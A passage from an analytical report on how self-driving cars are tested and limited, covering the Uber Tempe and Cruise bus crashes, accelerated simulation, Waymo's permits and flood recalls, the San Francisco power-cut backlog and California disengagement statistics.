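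The behaviour of other road users can change the result just as much. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) tested several research planners in simulated work zones. One of them, Diffusion Planner, collided in 52 percent of scenes when the surrounding vehicles followed their recorded paths, and in 39 percent when they could react to it. The first rate may be too high because real drivers might have avoided some of those crashes, and the second may be too low if the simulated drivers react better than real ones do.

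Specification problems are harder to see, because the software can do everything its designers asked of it. They affect even simple scores such as collision counts. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new Waymo release had more simulated collisions than the previous version. The old version had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new one braked earlier and harder. Waymo's engineers judged the new behaviour more cautious and made no further changes, since the release still met the pass mark. They may well have been right, but they could not have determined this from the collision count.

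### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. The report also explains why the car's software did so little to avoid the crash by itself.

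The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, while the car was travelling at 44 miles per hour. The software then changed its mind repeatedly about what she was:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
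| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately along the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted where an object would go by combining its past movement with a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a lane, for example, would normally follow the lane. But whenever Herzberg's classification changed, the software discarded her past movement and treated her as a new object. It also assigned no goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. In the NTSB's words, the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still have predicted a crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her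 as one.

The braking rules made things worse. When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second without warning the safety driver. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely, which was no longer possible. The car therefore sounded an alert, began to slow gradually and hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at the permitted maximum for the full 1.2 seconds would have cut the impact speed to below 20 miles per hour. This ignores the time the brakes need to take effect, and Uber's software also limited how quickly braking could increase.

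Uber already knew about jaywalking on this route, so more driving would not have revealed it. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles at 11.2 miles a lap, and its safety drivers told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber even trained these drivers on a closed course with motorised dummies, some of which imitated jaywalkers, but it did not require its software to account for jaywalking.

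After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past movement when its classification changes, and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the one-second pause. In a simulation of the crash, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time. This is weak evidence that it would work in other situations, because Uber's engineers knew which crash they had to prevent.

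Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking system during automated driving. Volvo simulated how that system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three, although Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also restaged the crash on a track using a dummy with a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially. Existing methods could therefore test this situation once someone had decided that the car must be able to handle it.

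### Cruise and the articulated bus

On 23 March 2023 a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a San Francisco city bus at about 10 miles per hour. The crash damaged the car's front fender and injured nobody. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint, and had pulled out from a stop and then slowed. Cruise described the bus's behavior as reasonable and predictable in *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*.

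The error came from how the software predicted the movement of vehicles that bend. At first the car's sensors detected both sections of the bus, and the software identified them as connected. As the bus pulled into the lane, the rear section hid the front one. The software kept predicting that the front section would move forward and the rear would follow. When the bus braked, the sensors still detected the rear section directly ahead, but the software gave too much weight to its prediction about the hidden section, so the car braked too late. A simpler program that treated the back of the bus as an ordinary vehicle might have stopped the car in time.

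Cruise updated its whole fleet within two days and filed a recall of 300 vehicles on 3 April, which NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023). According to the filing, a software release on 12 January had introduced the fault, about ten weeks before the crash.

In *Cruise recalls 300 robotaxis in response to crash with bus*, Wessling (2023) quotes Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, who stressed how unusual the crash was. Vogt said the cars had driven more than a million miles without anyone inside to take over, met buses like this every day, and had never had another collision of this kind. He added that "extensive simulation showed that similar incidents were extremely unlikely to occur at all", even in very similar conditions. The crash had required a particular combination of positions, speed and timing, with the bus braking within a few seconds of its front section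 disappearing from view.

Cruise ran those simulations after the crash to find out how widespread the problem was, so the crash did not refute them. But the million miles add less support than Vogt's statement implies. Only the miles driven since 12 January tested the faulty software. Even if all million miles had, one collision over that distance is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 180,000 miles to one per 40 million. The claim that such events were extremely unlikely therefore rested mainly on the simulator.

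How unlikely an event is also depends on whether the probability is per encounter or per year. If each of the 300 cars passed ten articulated buses a day, the fleet would have more than a million encounters a year. A fault that caused a crash in one encounter out of a million would then cause about one crash a year, but an engineer could run thousands of variations of the encounter without reproducing the crash.

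The gap was probably in coverage. Articulated buses are common in San Francisco, so Cruise had very likely tested its cars around them, but the tests may not have included a case where the front section is visible, then hidden, and the bus brakes suddenly. Poor fidelity could also have concealed the fault, since it would never appear in a simulator that always gives the planner the positions of both sections. Cruise did not publish enough about its earlier tests to settle the question. The specification was clear, however, as Vogt did not expect the cars to hit the back of a bus under any conditions.

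### Accelerated testing

Running dangerous scenarios more often than they occur finds faults faster, but it distorts the failure rate. A statistical method called importance sampling corrects for this. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in ordinary traffic and *g*(*x*) its probability in the test. After *n* simulated encounters, the estimated probability of a crash in ordinary traffic is:

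estimated crash probability = (1/*n*) × Σ *c*ᵢ × *f*(*x*ᵢ)/*g*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *c*ᵢ is 1 if encounter *i* ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't. The more the test over-represents a situation, the less a crash in it counts. A situation that comes up a thousand times too often gets a thousandth of the weight, so on average the over-representation cancels out exactly.

Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes violently in one of every 10,000 encounters in ordinary traffic, and the test raises this to half of all encounters. The weight for violent braking is then 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 2,000 simulated encounters produce three crashes, all after violent braking, the estimate is 3 × 0.0002/2,000, or about one crash per 3.3 million ordinary encounters. Without the method, it would take ten million encounters on average to see three crashes, 5,000 times as many as in the test.

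Real traffic is harder because a scene contains many vehicles making choices from moment to moment. Each altered choice multiplies a simulated drive's weight by another factor, and a few drives with very large weights can dominate the estimate. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) addressed this by training simulated drivers to choose when to make a dangerous move and which one to make. To get around the curse of rarity, they removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the dangerous ones together. They then tested a real automated car on highway and urban tracks while feeding it simulated traffic.

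Their method made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same speed-up applied to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for deaths, the test would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles, and even the upper figure would be easily affordable.

The estimate, however, is only as accurate as *f*, the model of ordinary traffic. In the braking example, if drivers brake violently ten times as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate will be about ten times the estimate. A situation that the model cannot produce will never appear, however long the test runs. Importance sampling is therefore very useful for measuring how often a car fails in known kinds of danger, but it does little to reveal the unseen kinds that Koopman describes.

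Some related methods choose new scenarios based on where the software under test seems weakest. Kusano and colleagues point out that different releases may then be tested on different scenarios, which makes it hard to tell whether the software has improved. Waymo preferred a fixed set of scenarios for its collision-avoidance tests and used other simulations to search for unexpected failures.

### Generated scenes

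Engineers have traditionally built simulated worlds by hand or from their own fleets' recordings. Newer simulators use generative models, which learn from recorded driving to produce new scenes. Many are world models, networks that predict how a scene will develop if the car makes a particular move. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (Zeng and Dong, 2026) surveys systems that generate matching camera and lidar data, edit objects in recorded scenes, or train driving software inside the model's predictions. These tools could add a great deal of variety to a test set, because an engineer can request rain or a different road layout without waiting to record them.

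Small errors tend to accumulate as a generated scene continues, and the model may produce physically impossible things. Zeng and Dong also warn that more realistic images don't necessarily lead to safer driving. A generated cyclist can look convincing but move in a way no real cyclist would.

Adding simulated hazards to training data does not automatically improve real driving either. *RoboTron-Sim* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2025) used an ordinary driving simulator to create 13 types of difficult event, including jaywalking and sudden cut-ins. Training on these scenes reduced a conventional planner's error in difficult real scenes by only about 1 percent. Xiao and colleagues then adapted a model that processes both images and text, and gave it information about which scenes were simulated and how each camera was positioned. This version's error fell by nearly half. However, they measured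 the gain by comparing planned paths with recorded drives, so the software's decisions never affected what happened next.

Dash2Sim builds varied scenes from dashcam videos, which cover far more places than any company's test fleet. The software works out distances and the camera's path by comparing each video with street-level photographs whose locations are known. It then identifies the vehicles, cones and signs and places them in a three-dimensional scene. Ghosh and colleagues used it to turn 4,375 videos of work zones into 4,244 scenes from 17 American cities. They selected 2,201 of these scenes for tests in which a planner controls the simulated car.

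The planners did badly, even though the simulator gave them the position of every object. The best, which combined a trained network with handwritten safety rules, scored 57.5 out of 100. A purely rule-based planner scored 53, and the three purely trained planners scored between 18 and 33. Removing the moving road users barely changed the scores, so the main difficulty was the layout of the work zones. The results suggest that skill in ordinary traffic transfers poorly to temporary lanes, but they don't show how a commercial robotaxi would perform, because these are research planners trained on ordinary driving.

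Training on the new scenes cut the average sideways error of a separate camera-based planner from 31 centimetres to 11. Scenes from Los Angeles alone improved its predictions in 15 of the other 16 cities, and the benefit of adding more cities levelled off after about ten. This suggests that a company does not need recordings from every town where its cars will meet roadworks.

The benchmark still has the familiar weaknesses. Its strict scoring permits only the lanes the human driver used, which is simple but may penalise other safe routes. When Ghosh and colleagues permitted every mapped lane, the best planner's score rose to 68.8. They also kept a scene for these tests only if the human's drive scored above 90 in the simulator. This removes faulty reconstructions, but it may also remove the strangest work zones, where a person had to break the simulator's normal rules to get through. All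 the source videos show drivers who got through without incident, so the scenes contain no real crashes.

A generator of crash scenarios has to reproduce how people behave in an emergency. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares the output of several generators with real collisions. Real drivers brake increasingly hard as the collision approaches. In scenes from two earlier generators, LD-scene and Strive, the other vehicle mostly kept accelerating into the conflict. The paper's own generator, CrashSim, reproduces the braking and the order in which a driver forms an intention, notices the risk and reacts. A car that performs well against vehicles that accelerate into it may have learned to avoid behavior it will rarely encounter on the road.

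A generator could simulate a jackknifing lorry perfectly but produce the event a hundred times too often. A company could still use these simulations to look for faults, but it could not use them to estimate a failure rate unless it knew how to correct for the excess. Dash2Sim's videos have the same limitation because they all show work zones, so they can't be used to estimate how often a car will meet one.

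Checking whether the generator produces the rarest events at the right rate brings back the original problem, because a fleet would have to drive far enough to count them. Engineers can check the rate of hard braking or near misses much sooner, but they then have to assume that a model that is accurate about near misses is also accurate about crashes that hardly appear in its data. Police records can help with human crashes, but Kusano and colleagues note that these records omit some collisions and lack detail about how the vehicles moved beforehand.

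## Limits on where the cars may drive, and what happens at the edge

A company that cannot test its cars in every situation can keep them out of some. If the software has rarely driven in snow, the company can leave the cars parked when it snows. The company records such limits in the operational design domain (ODD). Ruling out snow is much cheaper than developing software that can drive in it, but the limit works only if the car or the fleet's operators can recognise when conditions fall outside it.

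### What the permit covers

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), sets out the ODD that the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved for the company on 21 November 2025:

| Condition | What the permit covers |
|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways |
| Speed | All speed limits |
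| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions, except widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | All hours of the day and night |
| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California, including Sacramento and San Diego |
| Vehicles | The Jaguar I-PACE and the Ojai, a newer model previously called the Zeekr |

This domain is very broad. Apart from the map and the choice of vehicle, it excludes only snow and ice, and the description gives no depth or percentage at which snow counts as widespread. "All rain" covers both drizzle and a cloudburst, so an engineer would have to decide what range of rain the software should handle before building a test programme from this description.

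Waymo also sets narrower limits within the permit. It can restrict some or all of its cars at certain hours, around certain road features or in certain weather, and can change these restrictions at any time. The version of the permit that the DMV approved in March 2025, for example, included freeways, but Waymo didn't offer the public rides on them until eight months later.

### How the permit grows

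A company that wants to run driverless cars in California applies to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and describes the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the cars are designed to drive. The DMV issues a permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, and the company must apply again before it expands the area. To charge passengers for driverless rides, the company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which reviews a passenger safety plan. The plan includes how riders find the right car, how they reach a human during the trip and what the company does in an emergency.

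The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) traces how Waymo's territory has grown through this process:

| DMV approval | Area | CPUC approval |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2022 | San Francisco and parts of San Mateo County | August 2023 |
| January 2024 | Added parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | March 2024 |
| March 2025 | Added further parts of the Peninsula, including San José | May 2025 |
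| November 2025 | Added more of Northern and Southern California, and the Ojai | August 2026 |

Between March and November 2025 the map grew, but the descriptions of roads, speeds and weather stayed the same. The same description can cover different conditions in a new city. In San Diego, for example, "city streets" include streets with trolley tracks. Waymo tells regulators that its technology is "highly transferable" and that it completes a validation process before driving without a human in any new area. The work-zone results of Ghosh and colleagues offer some support for transfer between cities, though a research planner's improved predictions fall far short of showing that a service is safe.

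San Diego's public transport agency objected to the latest expansion because it feared that stopped Waymos would block streets or trolley tracks. It cited a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. CPUC staff ruled that this was not a valid ground for protest, because the DMV decides whether the cars can operate safely on the road and they could consider only whether the passenger safety plan met the rules.

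CPUC staff asked Waymo in May 2026 how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its response teams, operational measures and messages to riders, and the staff found that this answered the question. The procedures the CPUC approved from this written description may well be good, but nothing in its decision indicates that anyone had tested them at the scale of a citywide emergency.

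### What a limit can keep out

In the formula for the field failure rate, limiting the ODD reduces *r*, how often the car meets a situation. If a situation occurs only outside the ODD, *r* falls to zero, and *p*, the chance that the car fails in it, no longer matters.

Keeping the cars out of a rare condition can prevent a large share of their failures. Suppose 1 percent of miles are snowy and the software fails 50 times as often in snow as on a clear road. If it fails once per million miles on clear roads, its overall rate is 0.99 + 0.50, or 1.49 failures per million miles. Parking the cars when it snows lowers the rate to 1.00, a reduction of about a third.

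Geographic limits are easy to enforce because the car can track its position and the routing software can choose only routes that stay inside the boundary. Weather limits are harder because conditions can change mid-trip and leave the car outside them. Standing water is particularly difficult because cameras and lidar mainly detect its surface, so a shallow puddle may look much like a flooded dip in the road.

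Limiting where the cars may drive also doesn't protect against rare events in ordinary places. Cruise's car hit the articulated bus on a San Francisco street, and a Waymo tried to pass the police traffic break on a freeway where Waymo was then allowed to drive. A company could exclude those roads only by giving up most of its service.

### The flooding recall

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo approached a flooded section of a 40-mile-per-hour road in San Antonio. Its software detected water that might be impassable, slowed the car and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports that floodwater then carried the car into Salado Creek. Waymo had started service in the city only that February, in a 60-square-mile area.

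The car had detected the water but responded too weakly. Waymo designs its software to drive more slowly as rain gets heavier, which is sensible on a wet road but does not help much if the water is deep enough to float the car. According to the recall, the defect is that on higher-speed roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be impassable.

Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank. One plausible explanation for the defect is that Waymo's designers required stronger evidence of a flood before stopping a car on a fast road, because another vehicle may hit the stopped car from behind.

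A car that meets water on the road could decide whether to stop by weighing the harm of entering a flood against the harm of a needless stop. Let *q* be the probability that the water is impassable. Stopping is better when *q* times the harm of entering a flood exceeds (1 − *q*) times the harm of a needless stop. If entering a flood is 100 times as harmful as a needless stop, the car should stop whenever *q* is above about 1 percent. If a fast road makes needless stops ten times as harmful, the threshold rises to about 9 percent. At a *q* of 5 percent, the car would then stop on a slow street but keep going on a fast road.

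A low threshold also causes unnecessary stops. At the 1 percent threshold, about 99 of every 100 stops would be at water the car could have crossed. Traffic Technology Today reported that in early May a Waymo stalled at water on North Lamar Boulevard in Austin while, according to witnesses, human drivers in the next lane passed through without difficulty. Making the cars more cautious about water will probably cause more incidents like this until the software gets better at judging depth.

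Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the San Antonio incident and paused its service in the city. On 24 April its internal Safety Board decided to recall 3,791 driving systems, all fitted to vehicles capable of driverless operation. Waymo estimated that all of the systems had the defect.

The interim remedy narrowed the conditions in which the cars could drive. Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep them from driving when and where faster roads were at higher risk of flooding. This reduces *r*, the number of floods the cars encounter, but does not change *p*, so a car that reached a flood could still slow down and drive in.

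A final remedy would presumably reduce *p*. NHTSA's letter of 11 May 2026, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, noted that Waymo was still developing one and required the company to describe it in an amended report. It is unclear whether Waymo has filed that report.

### Flooding after the recall

The interim remedy had been in place for a month when a storm hit Atlanta on 20 May. An empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road and got stuck, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo said the car "encountered a flooded road and stopped" (Quartz, 2026). Both could be accurate if the car stopped once it was in the water, but they give very different impressions of how well it coped.

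Other Waymos were carrying passengers that day. One passenger, a videographer for the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026), got stuck three times on a trip across the southwest of the city, and the commute, normally 20 minutes, took two and a half hours.

Waymo explained that roads had flooded before the National Weather Service issued any flash flood warning, watch or advisory, which are among the signals it uses to prepare its fleet. This is a good explanation, but it also exposes the weakness of the interim restriction. Weather alerts cover wide areas and take time to issue, while a single underpass can fill within minutes, so Waymo may first learn of a flood from one of its own cars, when it is too late for the restriction to help.

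Waymo then set a much blunter limit by pausing service in five cities, and soon in a sixth. Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* lists Atlanta, Nashville, San Antonio, Houston, Dallas and Austin, about half the cities where Waymo operated at the time. Pausing service keeps cars out of floodwater, but a taxi service that stops whenever heavy rain threatens the South is not much use to people who depend on it.

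Flooding stranded Waymo cars again in San Francisco on 18 November. Waymo had tracked this storm in advance and reduced the number of cars on the road, but some still got stuck before it paused the service at around 11 a.m. One blocked the flooded intersection of Oak and Cole Streets and another was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents compiled from press reports. The water was as much as three feet deep in places, according to a local account quoted in Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026).

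The November incidents may not involve the defect in the recall, which concerned faster roads, but they show that flooding was still a practical problem for the fleet seven months after San Antonio. Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m., before the next storms and the year's highest tides arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026). The mayor had asked residents to avoid nonessential travel.

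KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather* reports that Waymo paused service after a flash flood warning on Christmas Day 2025, four months before its car entered floodwater in San Antonio. Waymo clearly already knew that floods were dangerous for its cars, so the difficulty was recognising one in time.

### Stopping, pulling over and asking for help

A driverless car needs a fallback that its designers prepared in advance, because it can't improvise as a human taxi driver can at the edge of their ability. If a Waymo car meets conditions outside its limits, its software should bring it to a minimal risk condition.

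The simplest fallback is to stop in the lane, but this leaves the car in the path of traffic. Pulling over gets it out of the way if the software can find a suitable space and correctly judge what is around the car. However, pulling over can also cause serious harm. In October 2023, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while trying to pull over.

Waymo says its cars choose a stopping place in an emergency by the same method they use for an ordinary drop-off. The software uses sensors and detailed maps to weigh the space at the kerb, nearby road users, parking law and the likely effect on traffic. One advantage is that the cars use this method on every trip. But the conditions that force an emergency stop, such as a flood or a traffic jam, may also block the places where the car would normally pull over.

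If the car's software cannot interpret a scene with confidence, the car can request remote assistance, which often lets it keep driving. A remote worker looks at the camera images and can, for example, help the car find a route around an obstruction or make a turn in several stages. The worker can also play a message through the car's outside speakers to ask other road users to make room.

Two other teams handle problems that advice cannot solve. The event response team manages disruptive incidents and deals with police and firefighters, while roadside assistance sends people to collect a car. These people travel on the same streets as everyone else, so they will take longest to arrive when traffic is worst.

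Remote assistance lets a company release a car that cannot resolve every odd situation by itself. It can also be part of the remedy after a failure. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), on Waymo's freeway construction-zone recall, lists greater use of remote assistance among the company's changes. This is sensible for a single car that needs help, but each use of the same staff as a backup adds to the demand they may face at once.

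### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. California drivers must treat a dark signal as an all-way stop. Waymo had programmed its cars to do this, but the software sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm its interpretation of the scene.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published a few days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests for confirmation arrived together that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. As the power cut continued and officials urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups.

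Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dark signals. It has an obvious interest in that explanation, but it is probably right, since human drivers also struggle when signals fail across a city. The figure of 7,000 is of limited use because it covers only the number of crossings, not how long the cars waited or how many others were stuck behind them. If only 1 percent of the crossings had gone badly, about 70 junctions or lanes would still have been blocked.

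A simple queueing example shows why the fallback failed so abruptly. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and 15 remote workers, each of whom takes 30 seconds to answer a request. Together, the workers can answer 1,800 requests an hour. On a normal day, each moving car sends one request an hour, so at any moment about eight cars are stopped while a worker helps them.

Now suppose a power cut raises the rate to four requests an hour for each moving car. With all 1,000 cars moving, that would be 4,000 requests an hour, more than twice the 1,800 the workers can handle. The queue grows until only 450 cars are still moving and new requests have fallen to 1,800 an hour. The other 550 cars are waiting for help or receiving it, so the average stop lasts 550/1,800 of an hour, or about 18 minutes.

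| | Normal day | Power cut | Power cut with half as many requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per moving car per hour | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Cars stopped at any moment | 8 | 550 | 100 |
| Average length of a stop | 30 seconds | 18 minutes | 3 minutes |

These numbers are invented, but the sudden change is typical of queues. Extra requests cause little delay while the workers have spare capacity, but once demand exceeds what they can handle, even a moderate surge stops a large part of the fleet. Reality could be worse than the model, because a stopped car blocks other vehicles and a confusing scene takes longer to assess. If each answer took a minute, about 775 of the 1,000 cars would be stopped.

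Traffic signals often fail, and Waymo reported that its procedure had worked in smaller power cuts. This outage was rare because so many signals failed at once. A simulation with one car and one dark signal would not have revealed the problem, because that car would have received its answer within seconds. To find it, Waymo would have had to test the whole system together, including the staff, the communication links and many stopped cars across a city.

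Waymo responded by giving its software information about power cuts, so that a car can recognise a dark signal as part of a wider failure and cross with less need for confirmation. In the queue model, halving the requests cuts the number of stopped cars from 550 to 100. Getting below 100 by hiring would require at least twice as many workers on duty, most of them idle on a normal day, so the software change looks like the better remedy.

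It does remove some human checks, however. Waymo introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they may occasionally have caught a mistake. If the software now misreads a junction, a person is less likely to see it first. Whether this makes the cars safer overall depends on how often the remote workers used to correct them, which Waymo would know from its logs.

The company also said it would improve its emergency procedures and coordinate more closely with the city. Its January filing describes a team that prepares for such events through exercises and reviews. California's 2026 rules add emergency exclusion zones, which should help keep driverless cars out of a disaster area, although a car already inside would still have to drive out.

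Information about power cuts will not help much in other kinds of emergency. An earthquake could block roads, damage signals and bring crowds into the street, and the cars would need different guidance from remote staff for each. It could also disrupt the mobile network that connects the cars to those staff. A fleet needs a way to get its cars out of the road even when remote staff cannot respond.

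### What a safety rate covers

A crash rate depends on both the software and the roads and weather in which the company allows it to drive, so a change in the ODD can change the rate even if the software stays the same. Suppose a fleet has one failure per million miles on the streets where it already drives and five per million on a new type of road. If the new roads make up 5 percent of its miles, the overall rate is 1.2 failures per million miles. If their share grows to 40 percent, the rate rises to 2.6, even though the cars perform no worse on either type of road.

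A serious problem on new roads may not show up in the overall crash rate for some time, because most of the recorded miles are from older roads. Most of Waymo's rider-only miles come from three areas, and any new city starts with few of its own. To claim a low crash rate there, Waymo has to assume that its experience elsewhere carries over, and that assumption is better supported for a pedestrian stepping off a kerb than for a flash flood.

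In January 2026, Waymo described the human benchmarks on its safety website as being for surface streets, but its California permit also covered freeways. A good result against those benchmarks is useful evidence about city driving, but freeways need a separate comparison because they have higher speeds and fewer places to stop.

Pausing service in bad weather removes difficult miles from the record too. For ordinary crashes the effect may be small. If 1 percent of human driving takes place in severe weather and crashes are three times as common in that weather, leaving out those miles lowers the average human crash rate by only about 2 percent. The effect is much larger for a failure such as driving into floodwater, which happens almost entirely in the excluded hours. A fleet could halve its flood incidents by pausing service more often, even if its software remained just as likely to enter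 a flood.

Outsiders would need the miles broken down by place, road type and weather to distinguish the effects of better software from those of tighter limits. The permit doesn't show which limits applied on a given day, because it lets Waymo change its own restrictions from day to day. For example, the permit still allowed driving in any rain when the cars stayed in their depots during the November storms.

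## What disengagement reports measured

For more than a decade, the main public record of how driverless cars performed in testing was California's annual DMV files, which listed each time a human took over from the software on the state's roads. Journalists divided each company's miles by its takeovers and ranked the companies by the result, and some researchers used the same figure to measure safety. California dropped the reporting requirement in April 2026, after companies had complained for years that the figure meant little. The complaint had some merit, but the replacement also has problems.

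### What a company had to report

The old rule in the California Code of Regulations, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, counted a disengagement only if the technology had failed or safe operation required the test driver to "take immediate manual control". If nobody was at the wheel, a deactivation counted when the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it. By 1 January, each company had to report its disengagements for the twelve months to the end of November and the miles each car had driven each month.

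Each company decided whether safety had required a takeover. Suppose a safety driver brakes because the car seems slow to notice a cyclist. The car might have stopped in time, but nobody can observe what it would have done. One company might report every such takeover, and another only those its engineers later judged necessary. The DMV had no standard way to check, according to a 2019 article from The Verge mirrored on techyes.

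*Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) lists the nine fields in each of the DMV's disengagement records. Four identify the company, its permit, the car and the date. Two state whether the car could operate without a driver and whether it had one. The other three give the type of road, who initiated the disengagement (the software, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and what caused it.

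The rule required enough detail about the cause for a non-technical person to understand it, but many companies supplied much less. *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) reproduces some typical entries. Apple wrote "Motion planning timed out", Volkswagen wrote "Planner not ready", and Uber wrote "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion". A reader of the Uber entry cannot tell what was on the road or even whether anything had gone wrong.

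### The figures

In the first reporting period, Waymo had 0.8 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 1,250 miles, according to Automotive Fleet. The table shows some later figures. Those for 2016 and 2017 come from The Robot Report, and Waymo (2019) published its own for 2018. The 2020 and 2021 figures come from Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021) and Hawkins's *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California*. Cruise's figures appear in the 2019 Verge article and Hawkins's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*. The latest figures come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog that uses DMV data.

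| Company | Year to November | Test miles in California | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| Waymo | 2017 | 352,545 | 63 | 5,596 |
| Waymo | 2018 | 1.2 million | about 110 | 11,017 |
| Waymo | 2020 | about 629,000 | 21 | 29,945 |
| Waymo | 2021 | about 2.3 million | 292 | about 7,900 |
| Waymo | 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
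| Cruise | 2018 | 447,621 | 86 | 5,205 |
| Cruise | 2019 | 831,040 | 68 | 12,221 |
| Zoox | 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro | 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |
| Nuro | 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

The last column is simple division. For Waymo in 2025, 3,346,709 miles divided by 174 disengagements gives 19,234 miles.

If takeovers happen independently at a steady rate, a car that averages 646 miles between them will complete about a third of all 700-mile stretches without one. People easily misread this average as a limit. Consumer Watchdog, for example, wrote that Nuro's cars were "unable to go 700 miles without human intervention".

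### Causes

Kohanpour, Davoodi and Shaaban (2025), in *Trends in Autonomous Vehicle Performance*, sorted about 39,000 disengagements, nearly all from 2019 to 2022, by the cause that the company gave:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Operator takeover | 38.6% |
| Planning | 17.4% |
| Other road users and the environment | 16.2% |
| Control | 15.9% |
| Perception | 9.7% |
| Hardware and software | 2.2% |

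The largest category mostly records that a person took over, rather than why. The shares also depend heavily on a few companies. Toyota's research institute, Apple and Mercedes-Benz accounted for 61 percent of the disengagements, while Waymo, which drove far more test miles than any of them, accounted for 2.6 percent. The table therefore mostly describes systems that needed frequent help and may not describe the ones closest to release.

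Zhang and colleagues found a different breakdown in 14,282 reports from 2014 to 2020. They trained a language model to identify the cause in each description, using examples that three student workers had labelled. More than 75 percent of the disengagements came from errors in perception, localisation and mapping, planning or control. Before the analysis, they removed descriptions shorter than five words and stock phrases that Uber and Apple had repeated many times. This filtering probably explains much of the difference, because it removed many entries that gave no real cause.

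In the 2023 reports, Ward found only 312 different descriptions among 6,584 disengagements, so companies used each one about 21 times on average. Ward grouped the descriptions by their wording and attributed 1,926 disengagements (29 percent) to wrong predictions that led to a poor path. If one company pastes the same sentence about prediction into a thousand records, that sentence will dominate the count whether or not it is accurate. The count is therefore weak evidence that prediction is the hardest part of driving for these systems, although it may be.

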